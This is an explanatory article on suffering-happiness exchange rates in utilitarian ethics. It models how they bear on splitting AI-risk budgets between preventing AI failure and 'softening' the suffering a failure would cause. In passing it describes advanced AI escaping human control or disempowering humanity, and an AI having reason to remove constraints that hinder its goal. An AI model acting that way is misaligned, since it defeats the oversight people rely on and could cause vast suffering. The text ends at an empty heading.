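# Exchange rates between suffering and happiness in models of AI risk priorities

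## What is an exchange rate between suffering and happiness?

An exchange rate between suffering and happiness is the amount of happiness needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering, according to a person's values. The idea comes from debates about utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by how much well-being they produce. It is useful in AI safety because some work makes a catastrophe less likely, while other work would limit the suffering if one happened anyway. Anyone dividing a budget between the two has to decide how much weight to give suffering.

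### AI failure, prevention and softening

The catastrophe in question is an AI failure, an outcome in which advanced AI escapes human control or pursues the wrong goals, so that humanity loses most of the good future it could have had. Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively cede control. Experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are, and the scenarios vary in severity. The variation in severity matters most here, because limiting the severity of a failure is possible only if some failures are worse than others.

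Prevention is work that lowers the probability of an AI failure. Softening lowers the suffering a failure would involve, without making the failure less likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* borrows a comparison from engineering. A backup generator keeps a plant running when the main supply fails, while a fire suppression system, which softening resembles, limits the damage once a fire starts.

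The proposal to treat softening as its own field goes back to Lukas Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016). Gloor argued that for a truly good outcome, the right people have to build the first superintelligent AI, settle on a satisfying description of good values, find a way to program those values in, and guard against many failures that are hard to foresee. Avoiding the worst outcomes should be easier, since it requires only ruling out some possible futures rather than achieving one of a small set. Failures could also differ enormously in how much suffering they involve. An AI indifferent to suffering might run simulations, or fleets of worker programs, detailed enough to contain minds that suffer. Gloor also worried about near misses, in which an AI's goals are close to the intended ones but wrong in a way that may cause more suffering than unrelated goals would.

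His clearest example of softening is a backup goal. The designers give the AI an ambitious goal and a simpler, more modest one that takes over if the ambitious goal, as implemented, fails certain safety criteria. For example, the ambitious goal might be to fill the universe with flourishing people, but a programming mistake might make the specified conditions miserable for them. With a working backup, the AI would instead pursue something unambitious that is less likely to end badly. Humanity would still lose the good future, so this is still an AI failure, but one without vast numbers of suffering people.

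Gloor saw two difficulties with this: people with different values would have to agree on the safety criteria, and the backup would have to take over only in the right circumstances. He expected it to be easiest where the developers already take safety seriously. For less careful projects he suggested "dummy goals", test goals that are easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to use, and that would have tolerable results if a system unexpectedly became very powerful during testing. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds a more basic obstacle, that an AI has a reason to remove any constraint that gets in the way of its goal, and grants that many or all of the ideas may be infeasible. Because these ideas are only sketches, any figure for how much suffering a given amount of softening would avert is an assumption.

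Gloor's term for this area, "fail-safe" measures, can mislead because it covers two kinds of work. He defines the measures as ones that reduce the suffering an AI causes if control fails. But he also includes work on control and shut-down mechanisms for whichever kind of AI would fail worst. A working shut-down mechanism makes a failure less likely, so that part of his programme is prevention, aimed at the worst cases.

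### Expected value

Nobody knows whether an AI failure will happen. People usually compare efforts under such uncertainty by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results to get an expected value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future can go in only two ways. With probability 0.9 it goes well and contains 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering. With probability 0.1 there is an AI failure, and the future contains 20 units of suffering and no happiness. Expected happiness is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 units, and expected suffering is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units. To get a single figure one has to subtract the suffering from the happiness, and for that one needs to know how many units of happiness cancel one unit of suffering. Call that number w. Then

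expected value = expected happiness − w × expected suffering.

At w = 1 the future is worth 900 − 2 = 898. At w = 100 it is worth 900 − 200 = 700. The future is the same in both calculations; only w differs. Prevention lowers the 0.1 and softening lowers the 20, and the better choice is whichever adds more to the total.

### The exchange rate and the expected ratio

The number w is the exchange rate. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), define a person's "normative exchange rate" as how much happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering, according to that person's values. At a rate of 1, suffering and happiness count equally. A finite rate above 1 is a weak asymmetry, meaning that suffering counts for more but enough happiness can always make up for it.

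Althaus and Gloor compare this rate with the ratio of happiness to suffering that one expects the future to contain. In the example above, that ratio is 900 to 2, or 450. The future has positive expected value when expected happiness exceeds w times expected suffering, which happens exactly when the ratio exceeds w. A person with a rate of 100 therefore judges the example future good on balance, while a person with a rate of 500 judges it bad, even if they agree on every fact about it. Althaus and Gloor liken reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, a lottery that becomes less attractive the more one cares about suffering relative to happiness.

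People also disagree about the forecast. Althaus and Gloor report that notable effective altruists had privately put the ratio at 1,000,000 to 1. The pair thought this far too high, mainly because such confidence leaves no room for unknown sources of suffering, though they accepted a ratio above one, and plausibly well above it. They add in a footnote that ratio estimates seem meaningless without a specified exchange rate, and that their discussion treats extreme happiness as roughly as good as extreme suffering is bad. The forecast also depends on a value judgement, then, which means people can count the same asymmetry twice.

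Suppose a future contains 60 days of ordinary happiness and 4 days of severe pain, and a woman thinks it takes 10 days of such happiness to outweigh one day of such pain. If she counts days, the ratio of happiness to suffering is 60 to 4, or 15. This is above her exchange rate of 10, so the future is good on balance, with a total of 60 − 10 × 4 = 20. She could instead count each day of happiness as 1 unit and each day of pain as 10 units. The ratio is then 60 to 40, or 1.5, and her exchange rate is 1 because the units already include the weighting. The total is still 60 − 40 = 20.

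The error is to compare the severity-adjusted ratio of 1.5 with the rate of 10, which applies to days. The future then scores 60 − 10 × 40 = −340 and looks terrible. This calculation requires 100 days of happiness to outweigh each day of pain, a far stronger view than the one she holds. If the unit of suffering is made ten times smaller, the amount of suffering becomes ten times larger and w must become ten times smaller, because only their product affects the verdict.

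Double counting is easy to see with days of pain, but much harder to see in a forecast about a future full of unfamiliar minds, where the forecaster may have scored the suffering high because it seemed so bad. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö made a similar point about theories that give extra weight to the worse off. He warned that if well-being is not a purely factual notion, we have probably already included such weights when we judge how well off someone is. Simon Knutsson (2016) quotes this remark in *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?* and thinks that people's values often influence their judgements about how much happiness and suffering there is. Anyone who borrows a ratio from one author and a rate from another should check that both use the same units.

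### What is one unit?

An exchange rate between suffering and happiness needs a stated intensity and duration for each. The example with days worked because it specified the pain and the happiness. Without those details, a rate of 10 is meaningless. The same person might accept an hour of mild headache for an hour of good music, a rate of 1, but refuse an hour of severe burns for less than a thousand hours of that music. Duration matters too, since someone who would accept a minute of pain at a given rate might not accept a day of it at the same rate.

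In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord turns this into an objection. He asks what it could mean for suffering to matter more than happiness when neither has an obvious natural unit. He can think of two ways to put them on one scale. The scale could measure how morally good or bad each experience is, but then a unit of happiness matters exactly as much as a unit of suffering by definition. Or it could measure how much each contributes to a person's own well-being, which leaves room for suffering to matter more morally. But suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. The trade makes each of them better off, yet it counts as morally bad at any exchange rate above 2 units of happiness per unit of suffering, which Ord finds absurd.

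Knutsson replies that the missing unit is equally a problem for people who treat the two symmetrically. They also need to know what the units are before they can say that a unit of happiness counts as much as a unit of suffering. If happiness and suffering sit on separate scales, a rate of 1 is as undefined as a rate of 10. This seems right, so w = 1 is not a neutral default. He gives the example of a depressed person close to suicide and a researcher who has just made the discovery she worked towards all her life. One observer says the suffering and the happiness are equal in size. Another says that only a much greater happiness, perhaps one that no human has ever felt, would match that suffering. Both observers could apply a rate of 1 and still disagree about which futures are worth having.

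The second horn of Ord's dilemma also depends on where the asymmetry enters. Knutsson separates two steps, one from a person's feelings to how well her life goes, and one from there to how good the world is. At the first step, someone may hold that suffering is worse for a person than equally intense happiness is good for her. On that view, the trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness may not benefit anyone, in which case morality does not conflict with people's own interests. But applying a weight of 3 at both steps would give a rate of 9, which is double counting again unless one intends both weights.

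*Measuring Happiness and Suffering* (Knutsson, 2016) gives an example of subtracting suffering from happiness. If Ann's suffering is twice the size of the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana, the total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the group's happiness outweighs its suffering. This sum can state a fact only if happiness and suffering share one scale with a zero point, ratios on that scale are meaningful, and the scale applies across people. Economists widely reject the idea that well-being can be measured this way. Philosophers are somewhat more hopeful, and some have proposed units. One candidate, which dates back at least to the nineteenth-century economist Edgeworth, is the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that a person can notice. Benthamite, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a physical unit, defining one unit of happiness as that of the happiest brain that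 could be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering in the same way. A commenter objected that there may be far too many such units, each implying a different rate, and Benthamite agreed that this was a good point. The proposal shows that a rate other than 1 can be coherent, but not that any one unit is correct.

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018, revised 2021), Gloor argues that any claim that suffering matters so many times more than happiness must specify what is being compared. He recommends comparing the best possible happiness with the worst possible suffering, because a technologically advanced civilisation might efficiently create states far beyond anything human biology allows. This convention is workable, if imperfect, for questions about AI. Presumably nobody has experienced either extreme, so people have little to base their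 answers on, and Gloor takes this as a reason for considerable moral uncertainty.

### Ord's four kinds of negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism is the group of utilitarian views that give suffering more weight than happiness. Ord rejects all of them. Detailed replies to his arguments include the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* and an essay by Knutsson (2016), who objects that Ord makes strong claims without enough caveats. Ord's classification of the views is useful whether or not his arguments succeed. He does not assign a value of w to each view, but doing so is straightforward.

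| View | What it holds | Exchange rate w |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | None: happiness has no weight at all |
| Lexical | Both count, but no amount of happiness outweighs any suffering | Infinite for all suffering |
| Lexical threshold | Both count, but some amount of suffering is beyond outweighing | Finite below the threshold, infinite above it |
| Weak | Both count, suffering counts more | Finite and above 1 |
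| Classical utilitarianism, for comparison | Both count equally | 1 |

An infinite exchange rate describes the lexical view but not the absolute view, because the two views differ when two futures contain the same suffering. At every finite w, however large, the happier of the two futures is better. The lexical view also ranks it higher, using happiness as a tie-breaker, while the absolute view treats the two as equally good. Ord imagines a utopia without any suffering that is about to lose almost all its joy and keep only mild pleasures, which someone with the absolute view has no reason to prevent.

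Versions of the lexical threshold view differ on whether many mild pains can together reach the threshold. Ord defines it as an amount of suffering, which enough pinpricks might add up to. Others define an intensity threshold, a severity of suffering above which happiness can no longer outweigh it, and no number of pinpricks reaches that. The view leaves the exchange rate below the threshold open, so a person may weigh headaches equally against comparable happiness and still refuse every trade involving torture. People also dispute whether there is good reason to set such a threshold.

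Weak views need not have a single rate either. Ord allows for a nonlinear function, where the happiness needed to outweigh suffering grows faster than the suffering. If it takes 2 units of happiness to outweigh 1 unit of suffering and 200 to outweigh 10, the average rate rises from 2 to 20, so a single w can describe only part of the range.

Finally, Ord distinguishes people whose concern with suffering comes from their beliefs about the world rather than their values. They accept w = 1. Some of them believe that suffering outweighs happiness in most human lives. Others believe only that relieving suffering is, in many common cases, the more effective way to do good, which Ord considers perfectly reasonable. In the AI case, someone in this second group could favour softening over prevention simply because softening achieved more with the same resources. Raising w to explain that preference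 would count this advantage twice, the second time as if it were a moral weight.

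## How does the exchange rate enter the choice between preventing and softening AI failure?

Someone with a fixed budget for AI risk has to split it between prevention and softening. A small illustrative model with assumed inputs shows where the exchange rate w enters that choice. None of the cited authors proposed the model in this form.

### The loss formula

Call the whole budget 1. A fraction x pays for prevention and the rest, y = 1 − x, pays for softening. The model then needs:

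- p(x), the probability of an AI failure, which falls as prevention gets more money;
- H, the happiness that a successful future would contain and a failure would destroy;
- s(y), the suffering to expect if a failure happens, which falls as softening gets more money.

Assume for now that a successful future contains no suffering. With probability 1 − p the future is worth H, and with probability p it is worth −w × s. The expected value is (1 − p) × H − p × w × s, which rearranges to H − p × (H + w × s). The first H is the value of a guaranteed success, and no split of the budget changes it. The best split is therefore the one that minimises the second term, the expected loss:

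L = p(x) × [H + w × s(y)]

In the earlier example at w = 100, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1,000 + 100 × 20) = 300. Subtracting this from the 1,000 units of a guaranteed success gives 700, as before.

s is an average over failures that may differ as widely as Gloor expected. If 99 failures in 100 contain no suffering and the other one contains 100 units, s is 1. Softening could lower s by making the terrible case milder or rarer among failures.

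The formula also assumes that prevention changes only p and softening changes only s, but real projects can change both. A shut-down mechanism aimed at the worst systems would lower p and s, and prevention that almost succeeds could raise s by turning some failures into near misses.

### The marginal condition

The best split depends on what one more unit of effort achieves on each side. Let a, the proportional return on prevention, be the percentage by which that unit cuts the probability of failure. Let b, the proportional return on softening, be the percentage by which it cuts the suffering in a failure.

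Suppose p = 0.1, H = 1,000, s = 1 and w = 100. The loss from a failure is then 1,000 + 100 = 1,100, and the expected loss is 110. Cutting p by 1% reduces the expected loss by 1% of 110, or 1.1. Cutting s by 1% reduces it by only 1% of the expected weighted suffering (0.1 × 100 = 10), or 0.1. Prevention therefore does eleven times as much good as softening for the same percentage cut.

Preventing an AI failure preserves the happiness it would destroy and averts the suffering it would cause, while softening the failure only averts suffering.

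In general, a unit of prevention saves a × p × (H + w × s) and a unit of softening saves b × p × w × s. If the first is larger, money should move to prevention, and if the second is larger it should move to softening. A split that funds both can be the best one only where the two are equal. Cancelling p and rearranging gives the marginal condition:

a / b = w × s / (H + w × s)

Calculus gives the same answer. Setting the derivative of L with respect to x to zero gives p′ × (H + w × s) = p × w × s′, and the proportional returns are a = −p′/p and b = −s′/s. If a and b stay constant as spending changes, L is a convex function of x, so the point where the derivative is zero is a minimum.

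The right-hand side is the suffering share, the fraction of the total loss from an AI failure that is weighted suffering. It is below 1 at any finite exchange rate, because some of the loss is always lost happiness. Softening should therefore get money only if its proportional return is higher than prevention's. If the returns are equal, the next unit of money does more good in prevention, however large w is.

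The condition does not depend on the probability of failure, because a higher probability makes both kinds of work more valuable by the same factor. A person who puts the chance of AI failure at 5% and another who puts it at 50% should choose the same split, provided they agree about the returns and about how bad a failure would be.

This result depends on measuring returns in proportions. If a unit of prevention always removed one percentage point, it would remove a fifth of a 5% risk but only a fiftieth of a 50% risk, so p would matter. In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018) gives a reason to prefer proportions, taken from unpublished work by Ord. Percentage points should become much harder to remove when few remain, so a unit of effort more plausibly removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk exists. That seems a reasonable default, although nobody has measured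 the returns to preventing or softening AI failure.

### The suffering share at different exchange rates

Suppose a failure contains one unit of suffering for every 1,000 units of happiness it destroys, so s/H = 0.001. The last column of the table is 1 divided by the share. This is how many times higher the proportional return on softening must be than the return on prevention for the two kinds of work to be equally good at the margin.

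| Exchange rate w | Weighted suffering relative to lost happiness (w × s/H) | Suffering share | Return softening needs, relative to prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1,001 times |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9% | 11 times |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99% | 1.01 times |

Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally would favor softening only if it were about a thousand times as productive as prevention. At an exchange rate of w = 1,000, it would need to be only twice as productive. The exchange rate soon matters little above that point. Raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 increases the value of softening from 91% to 99% of the value of prevention.

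How much of the budget softening should get depends partly on how productive it is relative to prevention, so a share of 9% does not mean that softening should get 9% of the money. At that share, softening gets nothing if it is five times as productive as prevention. If it is twenty times as productive, it gets some, and each further unit lowers s, and so the share, until the condition holds or the money runs out. The critical rate, at which softening should first get part of the budget, therefore depends on the returns as well as on w.

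### Values and forecasts can stand in for each other

Dividing the top and bottom of the suffering share by H gives k / (1 + k), where k = w × s/H, so the exchange rate and the forecast of suffering affect the share only through their product. The share is 9% both for someone with w = 1 who expects s/H to be 0.1 and for someone with w = 100 who expects it to be 0.001. These two people should spend the money in the same way, despite their very different moral views.

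Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, proposes a framework for choosing between kinds of work by comparing a person's exchange rate with her expected ratio. The further the expected ratio is above the exchange rate, the more she should favour reducing extinction risk. The further it is below, the more attractive it becomes to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) or to improve the future without changing its probability. Althaus calls this rather simplistic and says that other factors, including tractability and neglectedness, also have to count. In the marginal condition, a and b account for these factors.

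The two frameworks have different thresholds because Althaus's ratio describes the whole future, while the suffering share describes only a failure. With p = 0.1, H = 1,000 and s = 1 again, expected happiness is 900 and expected suffering is 0.1, a ratio of 9,000. At w = 1,000, the future is clearly good on balance, with an expected value of 900 − 100 = 800, yet suffering makes up half of the total loss from a failure. A person can therefore be optimistic about the future as a whole and still have good reason to consider softening failure.

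Values also affect the forecast by determining what counts as good or bad, not only through the choice of units. Althaus imagines a hedonistic utilitarian who expects a thousand times as much good as bad, and an AI that wants paperclips, hates spam emails and expects ten times as much bad as good. Both weigh good and bad equally and may agree completely about what will happen, so their expectations differ only because they value different things.

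People who agree about suffering can still have very different values of s/H, because H depends on what happens after a success. Sittler calculates that if every century carries the same risk of extinction, civilisation should expect to last one century at a 50% risk and 99 centuries at a 1% risk. Suppose two people use the same exchange rate, and assume the same happiness per century and the same suffering in an AI failure. If the one who expects 99 centuries has a suffering share of 9%, the one who expects one century has a share of about 91%. They disagree only about later extinction risks, which have no obvious connection to suffering.

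### Models that set the value of failure to zero

Informal arguments for reducing extinction risk often use a simpler formula, which multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by the probability of avoiding extinction. Sittler, following Ord, calls this the "trivial model". It equals the expected value above when s = 0, namely (1 − p) × H. Sittler objects that both numbers are very hard to estimate and that the formula leaves out partial success, such as a civilisation that flourishes for 1,000 centuries and then dies out.

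His own model adds up the value of the future period by period:

V = sum over t of P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

P(t) is the probability of reaching period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings alive then, and Q(t) is the average moral value of their lives during that period. Separating the chance of having a future from the quality of that future was an advance, as was allowing Q to be negative. Sittler notes that if most of the future were bad, raising P or N would generally do more harm than good. People who expect a mostly bad future could try to raise Q without changing P, for instance by promoting concern for beings who have no power over their own lives.

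The model is less useful for softening AI failure. The exchange rate is implicit in Q, which is a net figure, so two people with identical forecasts but different values of w would enter different numbers for Q. Sittler also sets N to zero once humanity goes extinct. If an AI killed everyone and then created billions of suffering minds, the model would not count them.

A more recent model, the SF model, comes from William MacAskill and Philip Trammell's *Supplement* (2025) to the research organisation Forethought's essays on improving the long-term future. S, for Surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without an event that locks in a future of almost no value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive in this sense, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go is worth 1. The expected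 value of the future is then S × F plus (1 − S) times the value of a future without survival. MacAskill and Trammell treat that last value as roughly zero, which leaves S × F.

The model is used to argue that Flourishing (F) deserves about as much attention as Surviving (S). If S is 80% and F is 10%, removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while raising F to its ceiling would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. The model simplifies by setting the value of failure to zero, which does little harm to that comparison. But this also sets w × s to zero, so the suffering share is zero at every exchange rate. Softening therefore has no value in the model and is no longer an alternative to prevention.

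MacAskill and Trammell allow that an AI takeover can have nonzero value. They count a future as near zero only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and they place s-risks under Flourishing. The same AI takeover can therefore change category with the exchange rate. Suppose a success is worth 0.1 and an AI failure contains 0.0001 units of suffering, again a ratio of 0.001. At an exchange rate of w = 1, the failure is worth −0.0001, which is near zero, so it counts as not surviving. At w = 100, it is worth −0.01, which is ten times the cutoff, so it counts as a very poor way of surviving.

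They concede in a footnote that the classification can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found the boundary too blurry. They deny that futures after a loss of control are worth roughly nothing, and think some people should try to improve them. This aim includes softening but is broader, since adding happiness to a failure could also improve it. Their examples of work on Flourishing include searching for goals that would lead a superintelligent AI to produce a good future even if it disempowered humanity.

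Their estimates of how productive such work is also affect the marginal condition. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. If the same held for softening, b would roughly equal a, and prevention would be the better choice at the margin at every finite exchange rate. But Flourishing covers everything from space governance to the rights of digital minds, so the guess is weak evidence about softening alone.

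### How good would a success be?

MacAskill and Trammell's low estimate of F matters for H, the happiness at stake, because a failure destroys only the future that humanity would otherwise have had, which may fall well short of the best feasible one. Suppose the suffering in a failure is 0.001 of the happiness in a best feasible future. If H were the happiness in that future, the suffering share at w = 100 would be 9%. If a success would achieve only 10% of that happiness, the ratio of suffering to H rises to 0.01 and the share to 50%.

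Another of their arguments points in the same direction. Worlds that need saving are probably badly run in other ways, so the futures that prevention rescues should be worse than average. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F averages 10%, but 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the expected value of a future rescued from catastrophe is 1.9%. Using this figure for H and leaving the suffering unchanged raises the share from 50% to about 84%.

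MacAskill and Trammell mention a counterargument. If powerful AI turns out to need less computing power than people think, takeover is more likely, but a good future could also achieve more with its resources. They find the first argument stronger but admit that this is debatable. In the example, which uses invented numbers, the suffering share rises from 9% to 84% while the exchange rate stays the same.

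### Futures with negative value

MacAskill and Trammell state that they assume F is positive, so that raising S is good. A reader challenged this assumption in the comments on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the forum post that launched the essays. The reader argued that survival is good only if the future it makes possible is good, and that it might not be. Most wild animals may have bad lives, and people may create digital minds to use them, without knowing whether those minds suffer. Promoting flourishing therefore seemed more robust to the reader than promoting survival.

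Another reader doubted that it is more robust in practice. For example, rights for digital minds might protect them from harm but could also disempower humans, whom they would vastly outnumber. Another reply accepted the core of the objection but gave little weight to wild animals, because the Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so digital minds could eventually outnumber animals by a similar factor.

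The objection applies equally to the loss formula, which for now assumes that successes contain no suffering. According to a footnote in the supplement, worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also have a high risk of astronomical suffering, so the futures that prevention rescues could be bad on average even if the future as a whole is good. On some moral views, averting a catastrophe would then be harmful.

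In the essay collection *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says s-risks might be the top priority, depending on one's values and how tractable these risks are, but he mainly discusses how to make good futures better. In a footnote, he estimates from draft work that moral uncertainty should lead people to weigh bad things about 4 to 10 times as heavily as good ones. He also expects the creation of bad things to be rarer than missed opportunities for good ones, and thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He suspects work on the upside is generally the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

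His comparison differs slightly from the one between prevention and softening, but his weights can be used in the formula. With s/H = 0.001, his weights give suffering shares of 0.4% and 1%. With s/H = 0.1, a weight of 10 gives a share of 50%. A moderate exchange rate strongly favours prevention only if failures contain little suffering compared with the happiness they destroy.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider heavier weights in an essay that discusses groups threatening to create something other people abhor. If 1% of all resources went into carrying out the worst such threats, a person who weighs good and bad equally would lose only 2 percentage points of the future's value, since 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, and the future is worse than nothing. They conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even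 if this requires some sacrifice.

Some views do not fit a constant exchange rate. The loss formula assumes that twice as much happiness always counts twice as much, but on some views the value of good things has a ceiling, and one adds up good and bad things separately before combining them. Suppose such a view treats good and bad symmetrically, and a pleasant civilisation around a single star already gets more than halfway to the ceiling. A civilisation around 10²² stars, roughly the number humanity could ever reach, is then close to the ceiling. But if it devotes one star's worth of resources to bad things, these cancel more than half of the maximum value.

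Moorhouse and MacAskill think that views of this kind have serious problems, but these views can greatly increase the suffering share. If an AI failure destroyed such a civilisation and left one star's worth of suffering behind, the share would be about 1 in 10²² at a constant exchange rate of 1. With the ceiling on happiness, it would be more than a third, because the lost happiness can count for at most the maximum, while the suffering counts for more than half that amount.

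## At what exchange rate does the best split change?

The marginal condition compares the next unit of money spent on prevention with the next unit spent on softening. Dividing a whole budget also requires knowing how returns change as spending grows. Two simple assumptions about this, both applied to invented inputs, give very different answers. If returns are linear, the best plan switches from all prevention to all softening at a single exchange rate. If returns are proportional, softening gets nothing up to a critical rate and a growing share of the budget above it.

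### Linear returns

Suppose that each unit of money removes a fixed amount of risk or suffering, however much people have already spent. Then

p = p₀ × (1 − αx) and s = s₀ × (1 − βy)

Before any spending, the probability of failure is p₀ and the suffering in a failure is s₀. Spending the whole budget on prevention would reduce the probability by a fraction α, and spending it all on softening would reduce the suffering by a fraction β.

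Take α = 0.4 and β = 0.8, with p₀ = 0.1, H = 1,000 and s₀ = 1. At an exchange rate of w = 1,000, the possible splits include these:

| Split | Probability of failure | Loss from a failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0.10 | 2,000 | 200 |
| All prevention | 0.06 | 2,000 | 120 |
| Half to each | 0.08 | 1,600 | 128 |
| All softening | 0.10 | 1,200 | 120 |

At this exchange rate, spending the whole budget on prevention does as well as spending it all on softening, and an even split is the worst way to spend it, because each kind of work makes the other less valuable. Prevention makes failure less likely, so softening is less likely to be needed, and preventing a failure averts less suffering if softening has already made it milder.

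Multiplying out the loss formula gives a term of −αβ × p₀ × w × s₀ × x². The minus sign makes the loss a concave function of x, a curve that bulges upwards in the middle, so its lowest point is always at one end. It is therefore enough to compare the two ends. All prevention leaves an expected loss of p₀ × (1 − α) × (H + w × s₀), and all softening leaves p₀ × (H + w × s₀ × (1 − β)). Softening wins when

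w × s₀/H > α / (β − α)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.4 = 1 and s₀/H is 0.001, so the best split jumps at w = 1,000. A person with a rate of 990 should spend everything on prevention, and a person with a rate of 1,010 should spend everything on softening.

Applying the marginal condition mechanically gives the wrong answer here. At w = 1,000, the condition holds exactly at the even split, where prevention's proportional return is 37.5% of softening's and the suffering share is also 37.5%. But because the loss is concave, it is greatest at this split.

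Linear returns are hard to believe for a large budget. In the example, the first hundredth of the budget removes 0.4% of the risk, and the last hundredth removes about 0.66% of what remains. Prevention spending would have to remove a larger share of the remaining risk as the easy opportunities ran out, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Ord's argument for proportions. Linear returns are more plausible for a small donor. If her money barely changes p or s, returns stay roughly constant across her donation, and she should give all of it to whichever side does more good at the margin.

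### Constant proportional returns

Now suppose that each unit of money removes a fixed percentage of whatever risk or suffering is left. This gives exponential curves:

p = p₀ × exp(−αx) and s = s₀ × exp(−βy)

The numbers α and β are now the proportional returns from the marginal condition, with the whole budget as the unit of spending. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, spending the whole budget on prevention would cut the probability by 39%, since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and spending it all on softening would cut the suffering by 86%. These cuts are close to the 40% and 80% in the linear example.

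With constant returns, the marginal condition becomes α/β = w × s / (H + w × s). Solving it for the weighted suffering gives w × s = αH / (β − α). Before any softening, s equals s₀, so the condition first holds at the exchange rate

w* = αH / ((β − α) × s₀)

This is the critical rate. Below it, the suffering share is smaller than α/β even if softening gets no money, so prevention should get all of it. Above it, softening should continue until s has fallen from s₀ to s₀ × w*/w. Since s shrinks by a factor of exp(βy), this requires exp(βy) = w/w*, or

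y = (1/β) × ln(w/w*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A negative result means that softening gets nothing, and a result above 1 means that it gets everything. In the example, w* is (0.5/1.5) × 1,000, or about 333.

| Exchange rate w | Part of the budget for softening |
|---|---|
| 333 or less | 0% |
| 500 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 90% |
| About 2,460 or more | 100% |

A mixture is now better than either extreme because the first units of spending on each side reduce the expected loss the most. At w = 1,000, the best split leaves an expected loss of 106, compared with 121 for all prevention and 114 for all softening. Between the two ends of the table, each doubling of the exchange rate moves another 35% of the budget to softening. If the proportional returns diminish with spending, the change is more gradual.

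The formula for w* also gives the jump in the linear case. In both cases, softening first becomes worthwhile when the suffering share before any spending reaches α/β. That ratio is one half in the linear example and one quarter here, so the threshold is 1,000 there and 333 here.

Making softening more productive always lowers the critical rate, but it can also reduce the share of the budget that softening should get. If β rises from 2 to 4, the critical rate falls from 333 to 143, and at w = 1,000 softening's share falls from 55% to 49%. The share falls because more productive softening reduces suffering so quickly that prevention becomes the better use of money sooner.

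The best split also depends on the size of the budget. At w = 1,000, it spends enough on softening to cut the suffering in a failure to a third of its original level, which costs the same whatever the budget. If the budget doubles, softening's share falls from 55% to 27%, and the added money all goes to prevention. If the budget halves, softening gets the whole budget. The percentages in the table therefore apply to the combined spending of everyone working on the problem, so a single donor would first need to look at what others already fund.

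### When prevention wins at every exchange rate

Under the marginal condition, the next unit of money should not go to softening if softening's proportional return is no higher than prevention's. In both cases here, the same is true of the whole budget. If α is at least as large as β, even a person with an exchange rate of a billion should spend everything on prevention.

This depends on the model's assumptions that a success contains no suffering and that prevention does not make the remaining failures worse. If both hold, a person who doubts that softening works proportionally better than prevention can choose without first settling on an exchange rate.

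### The critical rate under different assumptions

The critical rate depends on only two ratios, β/α and s₀/H. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by α and s₀ gives

w* = (H/s₀) / (β/α − 1)

| Softening's return relative to prevention's (β/α) | s₀/H = 0.1 | s₀/H = 0.001 | s₀/H = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.25 | 40 | 4,000 | 4 million |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
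| 4 | 3.3 | 333 | 333,000 |
| 11 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |

When softening is only slightly more productive than prevention, a small increase in its productivity greatly lowers the critical rate. For example, raising β/α from 1.25 to 2 divides the rate by four. When softening is already many times more productive, doubling β/α only about halves the rate.

A weak asymmetry may therefore make no difference to the budget. With β/α at 4 and s₀/H at 0.001, the best split is to spend everything on prevention at an exchange rate of 1 and at every rate from 2 to 100. Someone who used to weigh suffering and happiness equally, and now thinks suffering counts a hundred times as much, should not change how she spends her money.

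If a failure would contain a hundred times as much suffering, so that s₀/H is 0.1, the critical rate falls to 3.3. Over the range of weights that MacAskill drew from moral uncertainty, softening's share of the budget then rises from 9% at a rate of 4 to 55% at a rate of 10. At rates of about 25 or more, softening gets the whole budget.

### Published judgements about probability and effectiveness

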